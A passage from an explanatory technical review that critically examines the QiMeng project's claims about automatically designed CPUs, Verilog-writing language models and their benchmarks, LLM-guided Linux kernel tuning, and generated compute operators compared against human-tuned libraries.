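With a CPI of 2.3, the processor would need a clock of about 4.8 GHz to reach the published score, which is not realistic for a 28-nanometre chip. The estimate of 330 instructions per run is rough, but it would have to be about three times the true number to bring the clock down to 1.5 GHz. At 1.5 GHz and a CPI of 2.3, the processor would complete about 2 million Dhrystone runs per second, a third of the published score.

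One possible explanation is that the CPI was measured on larger programs, such as Linux or SPEC, which would wait for memory much more often than Dhrystone. The finished chip would run faster than the FPGA, so each wait would take more clock cycles. A 100-nanosecond wait lasts 10 cycles at 100 MHz but 150 at 1.5 GHz. Unless the chip had a larger cache, its CPI on such programs would probably be worse than 2.3.

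The preprint may also have given the inverse by mistake, in which case the processor completes 2.3 instructions per tick. This would fit the other numbers fairly well. The required clock would be about 0.9 GHz, which is realistic. And if each instruction could start together with the one before it 70.47% of the time, groups of up to four would contain about 2.55 instructions on average. The published data are not enough to determine which explanation, if either, is right.

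Even an exact tie on Dhrystone would be weak evidence of how the two processors compare on other programs. The A53's lead architect said on AnandTech that Dhrystone isn't a great benchmark because a processor can predict its branches perfectly, so the score depends largely on how many instructions the processor can fetch and start at once. This may be why the program-counter predictor adds only 3% in the team's tests. Dhrystone also favours QiMeng-CPU-v2 because it has four arithmetic units, whereas the A53 can start at most two instructions per tick. According to Texas Instruments, its version of the A53 has a 32 KB data cache, 16 times the size of QiMeng's memory buffer. It also has hardware for fractional numbers, encryption and processing several numbers with one instruction.

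QiMeng-CPU-v2 has a simpler job than the A53, which is a 64-bit processor. It uses the same basic 32-bit instruction set as the first CPU, with no instructions for multiplication or fractional numbers. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article wrote that being as fast as an A53 "could mean a lot of things", but that the new processor was almost certainly not as complex. The evidence supports only the claim that QiMeng-CPU-v2 matches a mid-range A53 on one small benchmark, in simulation and at an unstated clock speed.

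### Seventeen million gates

Cheng and colleagues give the processor's size as about 17 million gates and its area as 0.80 square millimetres in a 28-nanometre process, which leaves 0.047 square micrometres per gate. A simple gate in the first CPU's 65-nanometre process takes up more than 1 square micrometre. Even if gates shrank in exact proportion to the names of the two processes, which they usually do not, a simple gate would still need about 0.19 square micrometres at 28 nanometres, four times the area these figures allow.

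The registers allow another rough check. Three 2 KB buffers hold 49,152 bits. If the team built them from registers, each bit takes up about 1.7 square micrometres, or somewhat less counting the processor's other registers. In the first chip, a stored bit took up about as much area as six simple gates. At the same ratio, each gate here would take up about 0.3 square micrometres, leaving room for two or three million gates.

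The 17 million figure may therefore be the gate count before commercial software simplified the circuit, as the first CPU's 4.27 million probably was. It is also almost exactly four times 4.27 million, so the processor could contain four copies of the first CPU's logic, one for each arithmetic unit, plus a predictor that Cheng and colleagues describe as small. If so, most of the increase from 4 million to 17 million gates, which they present as an advance in the scale of automated design, would come from copying.

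The team also puts the processor's power use at 272 milliwatts. Registers account for 80% of that power but only 10% of the area. Power use rises with clock speed, so the figure is hard to compare with an A53's unless the clock speed is known.

### Automated pipelining

The group's separate method for automated pipelining must also handle dependencies, because an instruction may need a result that is still two stages away. Designers handle these with forwarding, which sends a result straight to the stage that needs it, and speculation, which lets the processor continue with a likely value.

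Conventional tools analyse these dependencies at the level of whole operations, such as an addition, while the method in *Revisiting Automatic Pipelining* (2024) works on individual gates. In a simple 32-bit adder, the lowest digit of the sum is ready almost immediately, while the highest has to wait for all the carries. If the next instruction depends only on whether the sum is odd, it can use the lowest digit straight away. The program searches the netlist for such short paths and places their gates in as few neighbouring stages as possible, so that the results can skip unneeded stages. For speculation, it builds approximate circuits that produce some values early and checks them with formal verification.

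The researchers tested the method on standard benchmark circuits and a large RISC-V CPU. Zhang and colleagues report that it made pipelines 1.57 times as fast on average, but they do not state the baseline. The reported throughput gain over manually designed pipelines is 37% or 31%, depending on the source. However, the Institute of Computing Technology writes that the method beats human designs "in some cases". The gain may therefore be an average over only those cases, and it does not show that the method usually produces better pipelines than people do.

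The result is still interesting because the program finds shortcuts that an engineer working with whole operations would tend to miss, which is closer to real design skill than copying known behaviour. The program could complement State-BSD, since pipelining can raise the clock speed while superscalar execution lowers the CPI, but Cheng and colleagues do not mention using it in QiMeng-CPU-v2.

### The 28-nanometre chip

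Both versions of the paper, from May and August 2025, state that the team was "taping it out with 28nm technology". A working chip would resolve several of the questions above, because it would have a real clock speed and outsiders could run larger programs on it.

No public report shows that QiMeng-CPU-v2 has been manufactured as a working chip. On the project's website in December 2025, Zhang and colleagues described only the first CPU as a taped-out chip. In the abstract of their 2026 review article, Guan and colleagues present BSD and State-BSD as one series of methods but mention no manufactured version of the second CPU.

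The lack of news about the second chip is only weak evidence that something went wrong. The team sent its first CPU to the factory in December 2021 and published the results 18 months later, in June 2023. The same delay from August 2025 would put a report on the second chip in early 2027.

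## Benchmark tests of models that write hardware code

The team made both CPUs without a language model, but it has also trained a family of language models to write Verilog from plain-language descriptions. It plans to connect these models to the BSD repair loop. For now it tests them separately, on benchmarks of small design problems with automatic checks.

### Why Verilog is harder than Python

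Zhao, Huang and colleagues note in *CodeV* (2024) that GPT-4 solved 88.4% of the problems in a common Python benchmark but only 43.5% in a Verilog one. Part of the reason is the shortage of Verilog code to train on. Zhang and colleagues add that hardware has almost no equivalent of LeetCode, a website of programming exercises.

Verilog also demands exact control of individual bits. A Python integer grows as needed, whereas a four-bit Verilog register that holds 15 goes back to 0 when 1 is added. And while Python runs one line after another, Verilog describes circuits that all work at the same time. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, illustrate the kind of mistake that follows. The specification asks for a counter that counts from 0 to 9 and then returns to 0. This answer is wrong:

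```
module bcd(input clk, rst, output reg [3:0] cnt);
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (rst) cnt <= 0;
    else if (cnt >= 10) cnt <= 0;
    else cnt <= cnt + 1;
endmodule
```

At each clock tick, the module sets the count to 0 if the reset signal is on or the count is 10, and otherwise adds 1. A Python program that added 1 and then went back to 0 on reaching 10 would be correct. In Verilog, the comparison uses the value from before the tick, so the counter shows 10 for one tick before it returns to 0. The condition should be `cnt == 9`.

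The wrong module compiles without complaint. To catch the error, engineers use a test bench, a program that feeds inputs to a module and checks its outputs. Here it would reset the counter, let it run and compare the count after each tick:

| Ticks since reset | Correct count | Module's count |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |

The module would pass a test bench that stopped after nine ticks. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) describes failures of this kind, in which a model interprets the specification correctly but lacks the hardware knowledge to implement it, and would probably have succeeded in Python.

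### VerilogEval, RTLLM and pass@k

The QiMeng papers rely on two benchmarks. The original VerilogEval has a "Machine" part, with 143 problems described by a language model, and a "Human" part, with 156 problems described by people. According to *VHDLSuite* (2026), most of the problems come from exercises on HDLBits, a teaching website. Version 2 keeps the 156 human-written problems and uses each in two forms, one that has the model complete a module from its opening lines and one that has it write the whole module from a specification.

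RTLLM has fewer but generally harder designs, including arithmetic units, memories and controllers. Version 1.1 has 29 designs and version 2 has 50. *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (2026) classifies the current versions of both benchmarks as tests of single modules.

A language model can give a different answer each time, so the QiMeng researchers usually collect 20 answers to each problem. They report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If *c* of *n* answers pass the tests, then for that problem

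pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. If 5 of 20 answers are correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@5 is about 81%. An engineer benefits from the higher figure only with a reliable way to tell which of the five answers is right.

### CodeV: describing code that already exists

Earlier projects often had a language model generate both the description and the Verilog, and much of the code was wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 described existing Verilog modules accurately 64.7% of the time but wrote correct modules 33.5% of the time.

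The team collected more than 1.5 million Verilog modules from GitHub and removed duplicates and code that did not compile, which left about 165,000. GPT-3.5 then wrote a detailed description of each module and condensed it into the kind of request an engineer might make. For training, the team used these requests as the questions and the original code as the answers.

The team used these pairs to train several open models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The best model's score on VerilogEval-Human rose from 34.6% to 59.2%. However, if GPT-3.5's accuracy was the same across the whole data set, about a third of the descriptions were wrong, and CodeV's method could not detect them.

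### CodeV-R1: checking the descriptions

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, found a way to filter out bad descriptions by translating in both directions:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, describes a module from GitHub.
2. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, writes a new module from the description.
3. A test bench gives both modules the same inputs and compares their outputs.

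If the two modules behave alike, the description probably contained everything that mattered.

The test benches have to be generated automatically because code on GitHub rarely comes with good tests. The team's software analyses the original module to find its inputs, outputs, clock and reset signals, then runs 100 sequences of 1,000 random inputs. Zhu and colleagues compared the software's test benches with ones that DeepSeek-V3 wrote. The software's test benches rejected 0.3% of correct modules, compared with 7.6% for DeepSeek-V3's. In circuits with memory, they caught 65% of deliberately planted errors, compared with 40% for DeepSeek-V3's.

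More than a third of the planted errors still went unnoticed. Random inputs also almost never include two equal 32-bit numbers, the same weakness they have when used to learn RISC-V's BEQ instruction.

The training has two stages. In the first, called distillation, a 7-billion-parameter model learns to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and code on 87,000 problems that two smaller general models had failed to solve. The second stage is reinforcement learning on 3,100 problems that passed the round-trip check and that the distilled model did not always solve. The model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer receives a reward of 1 if its module matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the successful answers more likely. The model learns nothing from a problem if its answers are all right or all wrong, so the program discards such problems and adjusts how many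 it tries next. This adjustment makes training 1.25 times as fast.

Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on RTLLM v1.1 from 57.4% to 72.9%, and on VerilogEval v2 from 65.2% to 68.8%. The two training stages together took 2,656 GPU-hours on NVIDIA A100s, which is little for a language model.

### QiMeng-SALV: rewarding each correct signal

CodeV-R1's all-or-nothing reward wastes information when a module has several outputs. Suppose a module must output the sum of two numbers and a flag that is 1 when they are equal. If a model gets the sum right but the flag wrong, CodeV-R1's reward counts the module as a failure. The method in *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) can still learn from the sum, because the Verilog code for one output is often largely independent of the code for the others.

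A model trained on CodeV's data writes five versions of each module, and a test with random inputs checks each output signal separately. When a signal is right in one version and wrong in another, a program finds the lines that the signal depends on in each. Training then makes the model more likely to write the correct lines and less likely to write the wrong ones, without using the rest of the module.

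The researchers tested whether this selection matters. A model trained only on fully correct modules scored 57.4% on RTLLM v1.1. Adding partly correct modules and training on all of the code lowered the score to 55.3%, while training only on the code for the correct signals raised it to 62.6%. The extra data therefore helped only when the incorrect code was left out of training.

### QiMeng-CRUX: a structured step between prose and code

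The wording of a problem can strongly affect whether a model solves it. *QiMeng-CRUX* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of eight one-bit registers that take in new values when the clock signal falls and reset to hexadecimal 34 instead of zero. A version of CodeV solved this problem in 85% of attempts when it received the opening lines of the module, but in only 10% when it received the same information as a prose specification.

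The CRUX model turns the request into a short structured note before writing the Verilog. The note lists the module's inputs and outputs, what it should do, and details that are easy to miss. To prepare the model for real users, Huang and colleagues made CodeV's training descriptions messier, for example by leaving out parts of the interface. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct code and for notes that make the reference code more probable. The model solved the register problem in every attempt, with either wording.

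The notes can also help other models. When Huang and colleagues added them to the specifications in VerilogEval v2, CodeV's score rose from 44.2% to 59.6%. They describe the improvement as consistent across models, but the pass@1 score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the general coding model from which they built CRUX, fell from 36.1% to 33.9% on RTLLM v2.

### The comparison with DeepSeek-R1

The table gives the pass@1 scores, in per cent, that the QiMeng researchers reported in 2025. The CodeV row is for a version that the team retrained later. Settings differed slightly between the papers. The abstract of the CodeV-R1 paper gives 68.6% instead of 68.8% for VerilogEval v2.

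| Model | VerilogEval-Human | VerilogEval v2, from specification | RTLLM v1.1 | RTLLM v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeV | 57.9 | 44.8 | 39.3 | 41.0 |
| QiMeng-SALV | 60.4 | 57.1 | 62.6 | 62.0 |
| QiMeng-CRUX | 65.2 | 64.7 | 62.8 | 63.8 |
| CodeV-R1 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 72.9 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.5 | 77.5 | 64.8 | 64.7 |

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, almost 100 times as many as CodeV-R1, which was trained on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 generated. It is impressive that the smaller model scored higher on RTLLM, but the benchmark is small, and CodeV-R1's lead of 8.1 percentage points on version 1.1 amounts to between two and three of the 29 problems. On VerilogEval v2, DeepSeek-R1 leads by the equivalent of about 14 of the 156 problems. On the second versions of both benchmarks combined, DeepSeek-R1 solves about 153 of 206 problems on average and CodeV-R1 about 141.

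The QiMeng system paper (Zhang et al.) attributes the 72.9% to RTLLM v2, where the correct score is 68.0%. The versions contain different numbers of problems, and *RTLuminate* (2026) warns that comparing scores across them may not be fair. The SALV paper claims the best results among open models, but its tables leave out CodeV-R1, which the same group had published five months earlier with higher scores. SALV does need less computation, since it does not produce long reasoning. CodeV-R1 scores only 7.1% on RTLLM v1.1 when its answers are limited to 4,096 tokens.

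Small differences between scores from different papers mean little. Papers have reported VerilogEval-Human scores of 34.6%, 31.9%, 22.9% and 11.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the starting point for CodeV-R1, SALV and CRUX. The researchers may have used different model variants, prompts and settings.

CodeV-R1's own score has held up better. Zhu and colleagues reported 69.9% on VerilogEval-Human, and Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA measured 69.7% when they tested the model in 2026. The speeds of the two CPUs have no such support from outside the programme.

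### Could the models have seen the answers?

Retesting the model on the same problems cannot rule out that it saw their solutions during training. It may have seen them, because HDLBits is public and the QiMeng training data come from GitHub, where people often post solutions to exercises.

The CodeV and CodeV-R1 teams removed training examples whose code closely resembled a benchmark solution. They measured the resemblance with Rouge-L, which finds the longest series of words or symbols that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps:

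Rouge-L = 2 × length of shared series ÷ (length of text A + length of text B)

If two modules of 100 symbols each share a series of 60 symbols, their similarity score is 0.6. The teams removed everything that scored above 0.5. SALV and CRUX use CodeV's filtered data.

This filter catches close copies, but a solution with different signal names and rearranged lines could score below 0.5. It also covers only the data that the teams added. Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-R1 had already been trained on huge collections of text and code, from which the QiMeng researchers could not remove any benchmark solutions.

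Zhao and colleagues also showed GPT-3.5 five sample descriptions to imitate, and all five have the names of HDLBits exercises. CodeV's training descriptions may therefore resemble the benchmark in style even where the code does not. This might help explain why the model did so much worse when the register problem came in a different form. No published test has measured how much any of this raised the scores.

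### Newer models and harder tests

By 2026, the comparison with DeepSeek-R1 was mostly outdated. In Liu and colleagues' test on VerilogEval-Human, which scored single answers and allowed no tools, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.8% and GPT-5.3 Codex 89.0%. Despite its small size, CodeV-R1 scored 69.7%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro lost most of its points to syntax errors that a compiler would have detected. Together, the 17 models tested solved 150 of the 156 problems.

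In *When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate*, Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, allowing up to two repairs if its code did not compile. It scored 81.3% on RTLLM v2, 13 points above CodeV-R1. Adding a program that could write a test bench from the specification and have faulty modules repaired or rewritten raised the score to 86.7%. With the same setup, the model scored 93.1% on VerilogEval v2. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, which probably score higher.

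In *ACE-RTL*, Deng, Yu and colleagues (2026) consider VerilogEval and RTLLM saturated, meaning that these benchmarks no longer separate good systems from better ones. They recommend Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems (CVDP), a benchmark with much longer specifications and code. According to *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026), CVDP contains 783 problems in 13 categories, including modifying and debugging existing designs. Some problems come as small projects in which an agent can open files and run tools. When CVDP appeared, *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025) reported that the best models struggled most with writing tests for other people's designs.

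Agents have since made rapid progress on CVDP. *ChipArc* (Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) combines Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, with a program that accepts a change only if it improves the test results. The system solved 89 of 92 CVDP agent tasks that involve writing or changing code. It also solved 38 of 43 problems from ChipBench, a benchmark that includes designs with several connected modules. These results are not comparable with pass@1 scores because the system could run the official tests repeatedly and correct its work. The QiMeng researchers published SALV and CRUX after CVDP came out but tested them only on VerilogEval and RTLLM.

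### From a passing module to a processor

A high score on small modules is weak evidence that a model can design a processor, which combines many of them. If a model wrote each module correctly 90.8% of the time and its errors were independent, all the modules in a 50-module design would be correct less than 1% of the time. Testing and repair can greatly improve these odds, but the modules also have to work together, which a benchmark of single modules does not test.

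A module can pass the official tests and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 448 CVDP designs that had passed and found that 31 (7%) were wrong. They had reference designs for only 216 of the 448, so the true number could be higher. New tests based on the failures they found rejected 22 of the 31. In a separate project, a formal check found a communication error that both the standard tests and 24 extra ones had missed.

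VerilogEval and RTLLM scores also leave out speed, size and power use, so a slow, bulky circuit scores the same as an efficient one. *GRADE-RTL* (2026) goes further and implements circuits written by CodeV and eight other models, both on an FPGA and as a chip layout. It includes only ten designs, and the encryption circuit AES-128 was among those the models solved least often.

Hardware code can be correct but far from efficient. Wang and colleagues used their system to improve an encryption accelerator that a language model had written. The final version took up 68% less area and used 83% less energy per operation. They did not compare it with an expert's design, so it may still have room for improvement.

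## Software timed and checked against human work

The QiMeng researchers can test their software more directly than their hardware, by timing a generated routine against a hand-tuned one on the same chip. The claim that QiMeng matches or beats human experts rests mostly on these comparisons, so its strength depends on how much effort people had put into the competing software.

### Choosing settings for the Linux kernel

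The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has more than 15,000 options to set before compiling it. They control such things as how often a timer interrupts the running program and which debugging checks to include. Trying one combination means compiling, installing, starting and testing the system, which takes one to two hours. A single bad setting can stop the machine from starting.

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *AutoOS*, gave the job to GPT-3.5. When they simply asked a language model for faster settings, it listed 10 to 20 well-known ones, and applying these lowered the score on two of three test systems. AutoOS instead takes the model through the kernel's nested menus one level at a time:

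1. Observe: the program lists the menus and options at the current level.
2. Prune: the model skips menus that are unlikely to affect speed or that might stop the system from starting.
3. Propose: the model explains what each remaining option would do to the target, and then picks settings.
4. Act: the program applies them. Turning on one option can make others appear, and these go back to step 3.
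5. Correct: after the last menu, the program builds and starts the system. If it fails to start, the model sees the error and the list of changes and names a suspect. If the model can't find the cause, a binary search does.

Without the explanation in step 3, the model's recommendations matched its own description of what the options do only 28.6% of the time. Two rounds of explanation raised this to 93.4%. On one system, a version of AutoOS without pruning or explanation changed 230 options. Five of those changes stopped the machine from starting, and this version cut the benchmark score by more than half. The full version changed 17 options and raised the score.

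Because the model's choices are partly random, Chen and colleagues ran 24 separate searches on each system, which took about a day, and reported the best result. The scores come from UnixBench, a suite that times basic operations such as copying files and starting programs.

| System | Machine | Starting settings | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyOS | RISC-V board | Vendor's, tuned by hand | 309 | 335 | 8.4% |
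| Fedora | Same RISC-V board | Default | 207 | 260 | 25.6% |
| Ubuntu | Intel desktop PC | Default | 3,885 | 4,238 | 9.0% |

In the 2025 system paper, Zhang and colleagues describe the 25.6% as a gain over manual expert tuning, but their own table correctly labels the baseline "Default". According to Chen and colleagues, only the PolyOS settings had been exhaustively optimised by hand, so the gain over expert tuning is 8.4%. Fedora's default settings probably left a lot of room for improvement. Even after AutoOS had tuned it, Fedora scored 16% lower than PolyOS had at the start on the same board, though other differences between the two systems may explain part of that gap.

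The UnixBench total is a geometric mean of twelve tests, so one large gain can raise it noticeably. On Fedora, the score for passing data back and forth between two processes rose from 66 to 137. Without that gain, the total would have risen by about 18%. Fedora's Dhrystone score, which depends far more on the processor than on the kernel, also rose by 2.5%, so some of the differences are probably random variation between runs. The overall gains are too large to be random variation.

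Chen and colleagues also ran the tuned PolyOS on LMbench, another benchmark suite, to check whether AutoOS's improvements were specific to UnixBench. PolyOS did better on 37 of 54 measurements, about the same on 13 and slightly worse on 4. This is good evidence that the settings help with basic operations in general. Tests with a database or web server would be needed to show how much users would notice.

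*BYOS* (2025), a later project on the same problem, reports more than 18,000 options in recent kernels. It warns that language models may propose options that don't exist or that conflict with each other, and it guides the model with a knowledge graph of the kernel.

### How the operator generators work

AI programs spend most of their computing time on a few routines called operators, above all matrix multiplication. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications. On the C910, a RISC-V processor, GPT-4o's plain version ran at 0.09 billion operations per second (0.09 GFLOPS). At that rate, the multiplication would take about 25 minutes. At the speeds Zhang and colleagues report, the OpenBLAS library would take 28 seconds and QiMeng-GEMM's version 13 seconds.

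Much of the difference comes from memory traffic. Each of these matrices takes up 64 megabytes, far more than the processor's cache can hold, and a plain program may fetch each number from main memory 4,096 times. A program that uses tiling works on blocks of 64 by 64 numbers, which fit in the cache, and fetches each number only 64 times. Programmers also reorder loops, rearrange the data in memory, use instructions that process several numbers at once, and fetch the next data while the current calculation is running.

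Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng-GEMM*, have a language model apply these five techniques. Human experts wrote a description of each one in advance, with hints and code outlines for each type of chip. The search then runs as follows:

1. The model writes a plain program for matrix multiplication.
2. It suggests several techniques to try next.
3. It rewrites the program once for each suggestion, using the matching hints.
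4. The search discards versions that give wrong answers, times the rest, keeps the fastest few and returns to step 2.

People supplied the strategies, and the search determines which to combine and in what order. This automation is useful, but it depends on someone already knowing how to make the operator fast.

*QiMeng-TensorOp* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) needs only one sentence from the user, naming the operator and the chip. A language model looks up the chip's cache sizes, registers and special instructions in the chip's manuals. It writes an outer program that divides up the work, and separately writes the small inner routines that do the arithmetic. For CPUs, the inner routines have to be in assembly language, which models write badly, so the model writes a Python script that prints the assembly code. A tree search then adjusts the block sizes and the order of instructions,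 with the model proposing changes based on which earlier ones helped. For example, if making a block 32 numbers wider has often helped, it proposes more steps of 32.

Attention is a harder operator because it chains several calculations. A language model uses it to compare every token in a text with every other, so 16,384 tokens produce about 268 million scores per attention head. FlashAttention, a widely used hand-written implementation, avoids storing all these scores in main memory by working in blocks and finishing each block while it is in fast memory.

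*QiMeng-Attention* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small planning language for this task. Its two main kinds of statement are "copy", which moves data between levels of memory, and "compute". When one "compute" statement directly follows another, the intermediate result stays where it is, which is the main trick in FlashAttention. The model writes a plan of about a dozen lines, fills in the block sizes, and translates each line into code for a particular graphics processor (GPU). Writing the same operator directly takes hundreds of lines.

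### Results by chip

The table gives the speed of the generated operators relative to a competing implementation on the same chip, where 1 means equal speed. The matrix multiplication results are for square matrices, and those for TensorOp use the better of the versions that two language models produced. OpenBLAS is an open-source library, cuBLAS is made by NVIDIA, and Arm Compute Library is made by Arm.

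| Chip | Operator and tool | Rival | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C908 (RISC-V) | Matrix multiplication, TensorOp | OpenBLAS | 0.99–1.10 |
| C910 (RISC-V) | Matrix multiplication, GEMM | OpenBLAS | 1.97–2.11 |
| C910 (RISC-V) | Matrix multiplication, TensorOp | OpenBLAS | 1.90–2.23 |
| K1 (RISC-V) | Matrix multiplication, TensorOp | OpenBLAS | 2.31–2.51 |
| A72 (Arm) | Matrix multiplication, TensorOp | Arm Compute Library | 0.94–1.02 |
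| A76 (Arm) | Matrix multiplication, TensorOp | Arm Compute Library | 1.01–1.21 |
| RTX 4060 (NVIDIA) | Matrix multiplication, TensorOp | cuBLAS | 1.08–1.10 |
| RTX 4070 (NVIDIA) | Matrix multiplication, GEMM | cuBLAS | 1.04–1.11 |
| A100 (NVIDIA), ordinary cores | Matrix multiplication, GEMM | cuBLAS | 0.77–0.96 |
| A100 (NVIDIA), Tensor Cores | Matrix multiplication, TensorOp | cuBLAS | 0.98–1.06 |
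| T4 (NVIDIA) | Attention | FlexAttention | 1.24–1.26 |
| RTX 8000 (NVIDIA) | Attention | FlexAttention | 1.30–1.35 |
| A100 (NVIDIA) | Attention | FlashAttention-2 | 0.93–0.97 |

The generated operators are about twice as fast as OpenBLAS on two RISC-V chips and close in speed to NVIDIA's library on most of its GPUs. On the A100, they are slower than human-written code more often than they are faster. For the first of three types of attention, the generated code reached 201 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS), compared with 208 for FlashAttention-2.

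The headline figures come from the most favourable cases. TensorOp's "251% of OpenBLAS" is for the smallest matrices on the K1. Its "124% of cuBLAS" is for one oblong matrix shape on the RTX 4060, a consumer graphics card. On that shape, cuBLAS ran about 14% slower than usual for that card. QiMeng-GEMM's 115% is also from a consumer card.

The largest speedups, TensorOp's "1291×" and QiMeng-Attention's "35.16×", are relative to code that language models wrote unaided, not to code by human experts. TensorOp's figure is for the Arm A72, where the unaided code ran at 0.01 GFLOPS. Because that 0.01 is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 860 to 2,600. Both figures show how badly the language models of 2024 did without a search and expert hints.

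The system paper also gives the wrong matrix sizes for TensorOp on the A100, though this doesn't affect the ratios. It lists results for 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 rows, but the TensorOp paper by Zhang and colleagues reports the same speeds for matrices four times as wide.

### How well tuned were the rivals?

OpenBLAS was a weak baseline on the two RISC-V chips where QiMeng did best. According to the TensorOp paper, the library uses a general C implementation on the K1, while TensorOp wrote assembly code specifically for that chip. TensorOp's automatic tuning also sped up the OpenBLAS code. On the C910, OpenBLAS reached only 4.9 GFLOPS with the largest matrices, compared with 9.0 on the C908, a smaller and simpler processor. Nobody seems to have tuned the library properly for the C910. On the C908, TensorOp's advantage nearly disappears.

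Some of the OpenBLAS data may also be wrong. The paper gives exactly the same speeds on the C910 and the K1 for four oblong matrix shapes, which is unlikely to happen by chance on two different chips. The two chips' results for square matrices differ, so any error here does not affect the table above.

cuBLAS on the A100 is at the other extreme. NVIDIA rates the chip's Tensor Cores, its special circuits for matrix arithmetic, at 312 TFLOPS for 16-bit numbers. cuBLAS reached 298 on the largest square matrices, about 96% of that limit, and TensorOp reached 293. It is impressive that an automatic tool came so close, but neither side had much room to win. QiMeng-GEMM's tests on the A100 are less relevant to AI because they used the ordinary cores, on which even cuBLAS managed only 19 TFLOPS.

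FlashAttention-2, the strongest human-written rival in the attention tests, doesn't run on the older T4 and RTX 8000 cards. On those cards, Zhou and colleagues compared their code with version 1.0.9 of the original FlashAttention instead, and theirs was 1.6 to 2.1 times as fast. The closest competitor there was FlexAttention, a general tool that generates attention code from a description. Fast code for these cards, which experts had neglected, would be valuable to anyone who still owns them.

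The other notable win was on a newer type of attention that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses in its models. The generated code ran at 175.9 TFLOPS, compared with 81.7 for cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural networks. cuDNN reached about 190 TFLOPS on the standard types on the same chip, so NVIDIA had probably not yet put much work into the new one.

The same pattern holds for convolution, the main operator in image recognition. On the Arm A76, TensorOp was up to 2.2 times as fast as OpenBLAS for the three layers the system paper lists. But OpenBLAS only handles matrices, so a program first has to rearrange the image data. On the A100, TensorOp ran at 0.92 to 1.01 times the speed of cuDNN.

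QiMeng's tools therefore gain the most where people have done the least tuning. That limits the claim that the tools surpass experts, but they may be most useful in those cases, since chip makers release new designs faster than programmers can write libraries for them.

TensorOp generated a matrix multiplication routine for the A100 in 12 minutes, while a software engineer with five years' experience took a 40-hour week, which gives the published 200-fold saving in labour. That figure leaves out the time experts spent writing the hints. The engineers' code was also a much weaker baseline than library code. On the A76, the generated code was 26 times as fast as the engineer's, but at most 1.21 times as fast as Arm's library on square matrices.

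### Generated operators in 2026

The early tools each handled one or two operators. *QiMeng-Kernel* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a wide range of them. (GPU programmers call operators "kernels", which are unrelated to the Linux kernel.) One part of the system decides which optimisation to make next, and another writes the code for it in small steps, so that an error in one step doesn't ruin the whole program.

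The researchers tested QiMeng on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing faster replacements for code in PyTorch, a popular AI framework. Nearly 100% of the generated programs were correct for single operators and short sequences of them, and 70% were correct for complete neural networks. On TritonBench, a harder test, the best accuracy was 59.64%. Unaided models were far less accurate, but a programmer would still have to check the output for anything large.

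The best speed on KernelBench was 2.2 times that of PyTorch Eager, PyTorch's default mode. Eager runs each operation separately and stores the result before starting the next. A program that merges two operations can beat it without making either one faster, so Eager is easier to beat than cuBLAS.

Many other groups now work on the problem. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites QiMeng's four operator papers alongside many similar systems. One newer system, *CuTeGen* (2026), also compiles, tests and times each version and feeds the results back to a language model. It withholds detailed performance measurements at first because they can lead the model to refine a poor design. The paper compares CuTeGen mainly with CudaForge, another automatic generator, rather than with a library written by people.

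Researchers have also started to look for more realistic tests. *FastKernels* (2026) is a benchmark for generated operators in production, and it cites another, SOL-ExecBench, that measures operators against the limits of the hardware. Hardware limits are a better standard than a library because they don't depend on how much effort went into the library's code.

Speeding up one operator may also do little for a complete program. If an operator takes up a share *p* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole program speeds up by a factor of

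1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

By Amdahl's law, from 1967, if DeepSeek's type of attention took 30% of a program's time, making it 2.15 times as fast would speed up the program by only 19%. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) addresses this question for generated operators.

### Translating a program with QiMeng-Xpiler

Programs written for one company's AI chips usually don't run on another's. QiMeng-Xpiler, the tool that comes closest to the planned Software Design Agent, translates operators between four systems: CUDA for NVIDIA GPUs, HIP for AMD GPUs, BANG C for Cambricon's AI chips, and C with special instructions for Intel CPUs. In *QiMeng-Xpiler*, Dong, Wen and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4 to draft the translations and a solver to repair them.

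Suppose an NVIDIA program adds two lists of 2,309 numbers. It starts three blocks of 1,024 threads, and each thread handles one number:

```
i = blockIdx.x * 1024 + threadIdx.x;
if (i < 2309) out[i] = a[i] + b[i];
```

A Cambricon chip works differently. One instruction adds two whole lists, but the data must first be in a particular on-chip memory. Xpiler makes the change in several small transformations. The first turns the threads into an ordinary loop:

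```
for (i = 0; i < 2309; i++) out[i] = a[i] + b[i];
```

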